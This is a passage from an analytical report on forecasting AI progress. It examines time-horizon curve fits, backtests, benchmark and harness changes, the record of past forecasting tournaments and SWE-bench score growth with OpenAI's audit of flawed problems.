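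Ge and colleagues also describe how growth could look exponential for years and then stop. In their model, the time horizon depends on the quality of the base model multiplied by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. If three such components each double every year, their product grows eightfold a year. As the components flatten one by one, annual growth falls to fourfold, then twofold, and then stops. Sustained exponential growth therefore requires new components. Ge and colleagues estimate that base models passed the midpoint of their S-curve in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough arrives.

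The sigmoid's closer fit is weaker evidence than it appears. Its root-mean-square error, a measure that gives large misses extra weight, is about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to logarithms. Errors in minutes give early models almost no weight, so a curve fitted this way mostly describes the last year or so of data. For example, a curve that puts GPT-4 at 1 minute instead of 5.4 is wrong by a factor of five, but the squared error is only about 19. Putting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 150 minutes instead of 173 produces a squared error of 529, even though the estimate is only 13% off.

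Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair for this reason. They also acknowledge that their models have more adjustable parameters and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. A version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The analysis better supports the more cautious claim that such forecasts are fragile.

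Later results also count against the fitted curves. The simple sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, around June 2025. METR's estimates then were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in the same month as the paper, and its entire confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, is above that ceiling. The two-component model fit the data for longer, but a horizon of about a week in September 2026 is hard to reconcile with levelling off from July. METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, was also much too low, giving about 8 hours for September 2026 when extended from GPT-5's original estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes.

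Defenders of the two-component model could attribute the overshoot to a new component, and they may be right. But if they explain every overshoot this way, the model makes no prediction until somebody estimates how often new components appear. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this when they leave the likelihood of another breakthrough to experts in the field.

A fairer way to choose between curves is to test them on data that wasn't used to fit them. Epoch AI tested several curves this way on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributes to reasoning models. One of the three was the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line on that measure, so the acceleration means that time horizons had been growing faster than a single exponential.

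A more general argument for an eventual slowdown is often put as "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* agrees that this is technically true, since every process eventually meets a physical or practical limit. But the argument doesn't include a date for the slowdown, which a forecaster needs. In an epidemic, the size of the population limits the number of cases. Nobody knows a comparable limit for time horizons, and the early part of a sigmoid reveals very little about its ceiling. When the horizon is 10 minutes, a curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes grows only about 5% more slowly than one with a ceiling of 2,000 minutes, and METR's measurements are far too noisy to detect that difference.

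A forecaster should therefore assign some probability to a slowdown at any time, and more for distant dates than for near ones. The February 2026 fit is not a good reason to expect a slowdown in a particular year.

### What backtests show

A backtest applies a forecasting method to old data and checks how well it predicts later results that were hidden from it. David Owen ran an early one in 2024, predicting language models' scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, from the computing power used to train them. According to Pimpale and colleagues' summary, Owen could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. This would be expected if individual tasks improve in jumps at different times, because averaging partly smooths out the jumps. A forecast for one narrow skill should therefore have a wider interval than a forecast for a broad average.

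Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted an overall measure of the model and then converted that into a score. The two measures used were the model's Elo rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers, and a general capability factor, which summarises scores on many benchmarks in a single number. The table gives the root-mean-square error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

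| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general capability factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A model's release date predicted benchmark scores better than its training compute did, provided the method first estimated an overall measure of capability. A release date reflects better algorithms as well as greater computing power. It is also public, whereas companies no longer disclose the training compute of most leading models.

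An error of 8 to 20 points is substantial, especially since some tests were easier because the methods had to predict a period of only two months. We therefore can't infer much from these errors about forecasts a year or more ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues then made forecasts for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, they predicted 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best public harnesses. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they predicted 55% and 66% respectively. The 33-point gap between harnesses on SWE-bench Verified is larger than any average error in their backtest, so a forecast that doesn't specify the harness leaves out one of the largest influences on the result. They also warned that their method did not account for reasoning models and might therefore be too conservative.

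FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how large the error can be over a longer period. If the odds of success had risen by a factor of 4.75 a year, as on the invented test above, the record would have gone from 6.3% in July 2025 to about 29% fourteen months later. That would have been fast progress, but the actual record was 98%. A forecaster who expected such a projection to be off by only 8 to 20 points, as in the 2025 backtest, would have been far too confident.

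*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to avoid the limits of any single test. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, using the values that best reproduce the scores. The resulting index has no ceiling, and the best models improved on it by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

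Ho and colleagues backtested the trend by extending it from September 2024 and comparing it with the following year. The line slightly underestimated progress. They had deliberately picked a difficult date, just before the first reasoning models, and every model that later set a record on the index was a reasoning model. A straight line on a broad index therefore stayed fairly accurate through a major change in training methods, although this is only one test over one year.

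How large a forecast error looks depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the index's whole history and found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who assumed the slower pace would be 0.34 units too low after one year. By their conversion from the index to time horizons, that forecast horizon would be about 3.5 times too short. The same conversion turns steady growth on the index into exponential growth of the horizon, so the same progress can appear as a straight line on one chart and a steep curve on the other.

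Like METR's intervals, the interval on Ho and colleagues' long-range forecast is too narrow for anyone who is unsure whether the slower or the faster pace will hold. They project a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, so the top is about 12 times the bottom. Extending the two paces for three years gives horizons that differ by a factor of about 40.

In simulations, the method reliably detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months, according to Epoch AI's summary of the research. But Ho and colleagues also simulated histories without any acceleration, and the method raised a false alarm in 38% of them on average. Even if it detected every real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely when there was an acceleration as when there wasn't. A forecaster who had thought an acceleration 20% likely should raise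 that estimate to about 40% after an alarm and look for other evidence.

### When the benchmark changes

All these methods assume that a score means the same thing throughout the series. Corrections, new harnesses and new tasks can break that assumption.

When Epoch AI corrected 12 problems on FrontierMath Tier 4 and removed 7 others, it changed the highest attainable score as well as the tasks. If correct answers to all 19 had originally been marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored only about 62% on the set of about 50. Record scores would have levelled off below that figure and then jumped after the correction, and a forecaster might have mistaken the plateau for a slowdown in AI and the jump for a breakthrough.

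The correction cannot account for most of the rise from 6.3% to 98%, though. Even if the record-holder of July 2025 had really solved all 12 corrected problems, its score on the new set would have been below 40%. The larger difficulty now is saturation. On about 40 problems, 98% means a single failure, so the next forecast needs a harder test. Sarma and colleagues note in their RAND report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which leaves little time to fit a trend and then check it.

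Changing the harness can affect a score as much as changing the model. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, published on the same day, were 62.7% with the neutral harness and 99.9% with one tailored to its provider. In odds, those are about 1.7:1 and 999:1. On the invented test above, a change of that size would take about four years. If a forecaster's earlier data points came from the neutral harness and the latest from the tailored one, the fitted line would show a leap in ability that had not occurred. In an older example, Pimpale and colleagues measured about 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with their simple harness, while the best public result with the same model was 62.2%, so they made separate forecasts for the simple harness and the best available ones.

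When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. On the new tasks, time horizons fell for older models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and rose for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5), which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite an improvement but thinks it probably measures a slightly different trend.

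*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public evidence up to August 2026, examined this change using the seven systems in its sample that METR had measured on both suites. It found that one doubling on the old suite equals about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The ratio would be 1 if the new tasks had made every horizon longer or shorter by the same factor. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.2 gives about 137 days, close to the 131 that METR reports. The change of tasks can therefore account for most of the apparent speed-up between the two versions. The old suite also shows a shorter doubling time since 2024 (109 days) than since 2019 (196 days), so the change of tasks does not affect the comparison between windows.

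Joining two versions of a benchmark requires running the same systems on both, and seven systems are too few to do it precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch or compression of the scale would take about 23 to 31 systems, depending on the benchmark. The result can also depend on the units used to compare scores. When he compared six systems on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the differences between systems were about the same size on both tests in log-odds, but about 30% larger on MMLU-Pro in percentage points.

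Costa's audit also found few independent measurements. Of the 71 quantitative results in his sample, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative or its human completion times are wrong, all 52 share the error, and several forecasts that rest on them may agree only because of it. The sample is one researcher's selection of 62 systems, so these proportions do not describe the whole field. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a published time horizon and an estimate of training compute, which is very little data for forecasting how horizons will respond to larger training runs.

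Costa recommends that anyone who publishes a dated forecast name the benchmark's version, explain how it connects to earlier versions, and give the harness, tools and computing budget behind each score. He also asks for a backtest whose rules the forecaster sets in advance. Otherwise, a forecaster can try several scales and windows and report the combination that best fit past data, and its small backtest error is weak evidence of how accurate the next forecast will be.

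## How past forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Forecasts recorded in advance are a stricter test than backtests, because the forecasters had to choose a method before they could know which one would work. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2019 and compared them with the results. The early forecasts of language models' scores were much too low. Some later ones came close, but most of these were from people who already expected fast progress.

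### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The benchmarks were MATH (contest mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool AI systems) and Something Something v2 (recognising actions in short videos).

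| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |

The results for MATH and MMLU were in the far tails of the combined forecast. The other two results were within the range forecasters considered reasonably likely.

When the contest opened, the record on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% in a year, which would have roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, but the odds rose by a factor of nearly 14. Almost all of the rise came from Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, whose results came out on the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high.

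This coincidence only partly excuses the forecasters. In 2021, researchers had tried very few models on MATH, so there was little basis for ruling out a jump. Scores on other benchmarks had also jumped early. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The central forecast for MATH may have been reasonable, but the distribution around it was too narrow.

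The platform may have contributed to this by limiting how wide a distribution contestants could enter. Eli Lifland, a contestant, later said that without the limit the MATH result would still very probably have been above his 95th percentile. He gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH record in 2026, using software without such a limit. The score reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

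Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had been surprised that the contestants expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far too hard for models. But nobody had collected forecasts from researchers in advance, so this comparison rests on his impressions.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. At one point their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give about 74%.

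Extending the previous year's trend would have worked badly, because another 14-fold rise in the odds on MATH would have put the record at about 93%. Steinhardt looked at past rates of progress but also listed specific improvements that developers might make, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how much each would add. Developers made most of them. He had overlooked that newer models would train on more data as well as being larger, and he had expected only some of the improvements to arrive within the year. Two good forecasts are too few to establish that this method is reliable, but his published reasoning shows that he was mostly right for the reasons he gave.

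The contest rules also had a large effect on the result. The paper that reported the record MATH score included another version of the system that scored about ten points higher, but that version used training data the rules did not allow. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% using a tool for running code, which the rules also excluded. That score was almost 15 points above the official record, which had risen about 19 points over the whole year.

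### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They also tried to persuade one another and could revise their forecasts.

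The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
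| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts also underestimated progress, but by less than the superforecasters did. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four outcomes depended on better language models, and two also depended on better mathematics. If the four amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5.

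The experts may have done better partly because they knew the latest results. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% by 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due. The superforecasters later raised their estimates considerably, so some of them had probably not yet heard of Minerva or lacked time to use the news. Private information can matter even more. One participant in both this tournament and Steinhardt's contest skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before OpenAI published it.

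By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On these, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because individual errors partly cancel out. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

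This comparison is weak evidence that a forecaster of AI should extend the trend and ignore human judgement, because it covers all 38 questions, and many of them asked about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule does well on such questions. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million, so anyone who predicted little change would have beaten both.

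For the June 2023 record on MATH, a July 2022 forecast of no change would have been 19 points too low, and one that repeated the previous year's rise in the odds would have been more than 20 points too high. Steinhardt's forecast was better than either of these simple rules. In the tournament, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, but the pooled scores don't show how the groups differed on AI. The experts had given the AI outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had.

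Taking the median forecast removes errors that differ from person to person, but the median will still be too low if nearly everybody expects too little progress.

### The Metaculus tournament

The early forecasts underestimated what AI systems could do, but they did not underestimate everything about AI. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked at which percentile of the platform's combined forecast each result fell. If forecasts are neither too high nor too low overall, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

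Metaculus's forecasts were unbiased on average across all the questions because errors in different categories roughly cancelled out. Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. It had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, by an amount that could easily be chance. If half the results in a tournament fall at the 80th percentile of their forecasts and the other half at the 20th, the average is the 50th and the forecasts look unbiased, even though each was off in a predictable direction.

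Prieto considers whether AI advances quickly on tests and slowly everywhere else, but doubts that all of the other indicators are informative about AI. One set of questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had none of the graphics processors on which most AI runs. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when far less money was going into AI.

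The forecasts were generally not very accurate. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the permitted range, but their average score was well below that of other numerical questions on Metaculus. They were also overconfident. When Metaculus had been too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many results should have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

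Prieto found no clear sign that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than forecasts of less than a year. He also found no benefit from having more forecasters, although every question had at least 25. Forecasts on an earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias, but only 34 of those questions had resolved, too few to examine benchmarks separately.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

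The 421 participants in the AI Digest survey made their forecasts around the start of 2025, after years of rapid progress in language models. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, says they came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

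The survey asked about five benchmarks. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
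| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and the human expert baseline scores 1. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% and later corrected it, so the last column may refer to the lower figure.

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change from the starting scores. The 80% intervals were also well calibrated, with an average of 81% containing the benchmark result. However, fewer than 40% of the people who answered each question gave a usable interval, and those who did were probably more careful than the rest. All five questions also resolved in the same December, so they are not independent tests.

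The nearly perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. People who answered before o3 had a median about 30 points below the eventual result, because the record at the time was only 2%. Those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points above it. Combining the two groups produced a median of 40%. The later group also started from a number that was too high, the 24% from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the result, measured at most 18.7% for o3.

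The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark, where forecasts were too low. Some participants had argued that the tasks were hard but had not looked at how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Participants expected companies to train specifically for this prominent test, and expected scores to climb quickly towards the maximum. Epoch AI finds both arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the record stopped at about 81%, when 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model it had tested.

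Participants did worse on questions about the wider effects of AI. Only 58% of their 80% intervals for AI company revenue contained the actual figure of $30.4 billion, which was nearly twice the median forecast. One cause was that the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

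The participants underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, but they expected public concern about it to rise much faster than it did. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from roughly 0.4%.

### The LEAP panel

Forecasts from a broader group of experts have continued to fall behind AI progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys the same people about AI. The panel includes 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, among them computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

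In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and that the best score for 2026 will be 33% or higher.

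The median forecast of 14% was too low, but the size of the jump in ability is less certain. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2's score of 33% came from a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, compared with about two in the median forecast and one for each of the previous leading models, whose record was about 7%. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The earlier models had also solved different problems, three in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than all of them combined.

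A second LEAP forecast looked outdated before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

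Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means a doubling time of about seven months. That is roughly the pace METR measured for the period since 2019, and much slower than the pace since 2023. The experts may not have used the trend since 2019 explicitly, but their forecast would have been correct only if progress had slowed back to that pace.

The panel also predicted when an AI system would first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. If the leading systems' 50% horizon is now about a working week, and their 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, the 80% horizon may already be close to eight hours. This suggests that the 2030 forecast is likely to prove too late, although the measurement is uncertain and METR's newest tasks differ from those the panel considered.

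### AI 2027 and other bold predictions

Forecasters who expect very fast progress have also made mistakes, and some have graded their own work. *AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. It describes how AI could automate coding and then AI research by 2027, and includes many numerical predictions. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on the measures it forecast had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of change in the scenario would take about a year and a half.

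The clearest benchmark error was again on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the record rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual record reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario.

The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which version is used. METR's 80% coding horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the authors' model predicted. But the graph they originally published mistakenly showed a faster path, and the horizon had grown only 0.66 times as fast as that. The first figure is the better test of the model, though anyone who relied on the published graph would have expected much faster growth.

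The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a grade of 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. The authors prefer to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%, because they consider computing power less informative about AI's abilities.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The increase may reflect a change in what the group graded rather than faster progress. The group had dropped the predictions about computing power for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one it got wrong on SWE-bench Verified. It said its largest numerical error was on public concern about AI. It had also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's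 AI projects by mid-2026, but it found no sign of this.

Naam argues that the *AI 2027* scenario performs much worse when compared with real work. According to his analysis, the length of research tasks that agents could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted. His data cover only a few months at one company, but they measure something more important to the scenario than a benchmark score.

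The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reports that the group's staff did well in the AI Digest survey. Of 413 ranked participants, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo answered before o3 appeared, and came 8th among the 138 people who did so. The staff's weakest forecasts relative to other participants were on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. The three named here had agreed to make their results public, so the list may leave out colleagues who did worse.

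Some individual predictions were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any single human by 2025, and that another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, that year. Neither happened, so not every forecaster underestimated AI.

### Forecasts for 2026

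The AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it to new forecasts on 25 January. The questions cover the whole year, and the AI Futures Project, which helped write them, had published no results as of late November. LEAP's questions about the end of 2026 are also still open.

FrontierMath Open Problems is a list of mathematical problems that no human had solved. In one smaller question, Metaculus asked how many of them AI systems would have solved by the start of May. The 118 forecasters gave a 29% chance to exactly two and 8% to more than two, which left about 63% for one or none, the actual result. Forecasters didn't underestimate AI here, though this is only one question.

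In a broader, less formal assessment, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. He judged that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He judged company leaders slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18. He found that his own forecasts from March 2025 had also underestimated the pace of progress.

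Todd's ranking matches the 2022 tournament on superforecasters and experts. It is less useful for deciding whom to trust next, because it covers a single period of fast progress. Someone who always predicts rapid change will do well in such a period without any special insight. Company leaders also influence their own products' release dates and have reasons to sound optimistic.

### Why some later medians were closer

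The AI Digest participants had much more information in 2025 than Steinhardt's contestants had in 2021, because they had seen several benchmarks rise quickly. But the LEAP experts had even more information when they forecast LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, and their median was still much too low. So more experience of fast progress can't be the whole explanation.

The two groups also expected AI to progress at very different speeds. Half of the AI Digest participants expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050, under a definition that leaves out physical work and should therefore be easier to meet. A group that expects rapid change will make better forecasts when change is rapid and worse ones if it slows down.

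The AI Digest survey provides some evidence against this explanation. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The more cautious group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. However, 90% of all participants expected such machines by 2040, so even the more cautious group was mostly optimistic by the standards of the LEAP panel. We can't tell from this comparison how well people with the panel's views would have done.

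The choice of benchmarks also affects how accurate past forecasts look. The best score on MATH was 7% in 2021, so it could rise by as much as 93 points. SWE-bench Verified started 2025 at 72%, so a forecast could be at most 28 points too low. A smaller error in percentage points may therefore reflect a benchmark that was closer to its maximum score. In log-odds, the survey's error on Cybench was larger than the contest's error on MMLU. The odds of success on Cybench were 2.8 times what the median forecast implied, compared with about 1.6 times for MMLU.

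Organisers also tend to choose benchmarks on which they expect progress. A benchmark that AI systems have failed for years makes a dull forecasting question, and people may stop testing new models on it. If contests rarely include such benchmarks, the record will exaggerate how often forecasters underestimate AI. Adversarial CIFAR-10, which measured robustness rather than general ability, was one of the few exceptions in these exercises. Progress on it was slower than contestants had predicted.

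A better test would ask people with different views of AI the same questions, and choose the benchmarks by a fixed rule before anyone knew which scores would move. Until someone runs such a test, the survey's average error of 10 points applies only to forecasts of about a year, on well-known benchmarks, by people who follow AI closely. For a new benchmark with a very low score, the MATH contest is the closer precedent, and a forecaster should leave much more room for a sudden rise.

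## Coding: test scores and results in practice

In coding, researchers have measured both how fast benchmark scores rose and how much more programmers produced with AI, so a forecaster can compare test gains with practical results. The scores went from almost zero to near the maximum in two and a half years, while the gains in finished software were much smaller.

### From 2% to 94% on SWE-bench

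The best-known scores come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. *SWE-bench* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reported that the best model in October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the 2,294 problems.

Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the developers of one of 12 Python projects have already resolved. The AI system receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. It gets credit only if the changed code passes every test in two hidden sets. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the second already passes on the old code and checks that the change hasn't broken anything else.

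In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software developers had screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 196 of the problems would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. The screening also raised scores. With the same open-source harness, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the new one.

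| Date | System | Test | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 1.96% | 1:50 |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% | 1:2 |
| Start of 2025 | o3 | Verified | 71.7% | 2.5:1 |
| End of 2025 | Record holder | Verified | 80.9% | 4.2:1 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% | 15:1 |

The last score appears in a discussion of Anthropic's report on the model, *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*. On the Verified set, the odds of success rose about fivefold in late 2024, by a factor of 1.7 during 2025, and by a factor of 3.6 in early 2026. Some such gains come from changes to the testing setup rather than better models. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness and token limits in February 2026, according to the changelog of its *SWE-bench Verified*.

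### What OpenAI's audits found

By February 2026, the record score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes this slow rise to flaws in the test, though a forecaster could easily have concluded that progress in coding was levelling off. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found that 59.4% of these problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer.

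The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the issue didn't specify. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8% of problems, the tests checked for features that the issue never mentioned.

OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that an estimate for the full set would need a representative sample. The audit still found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the share was 5–10%.

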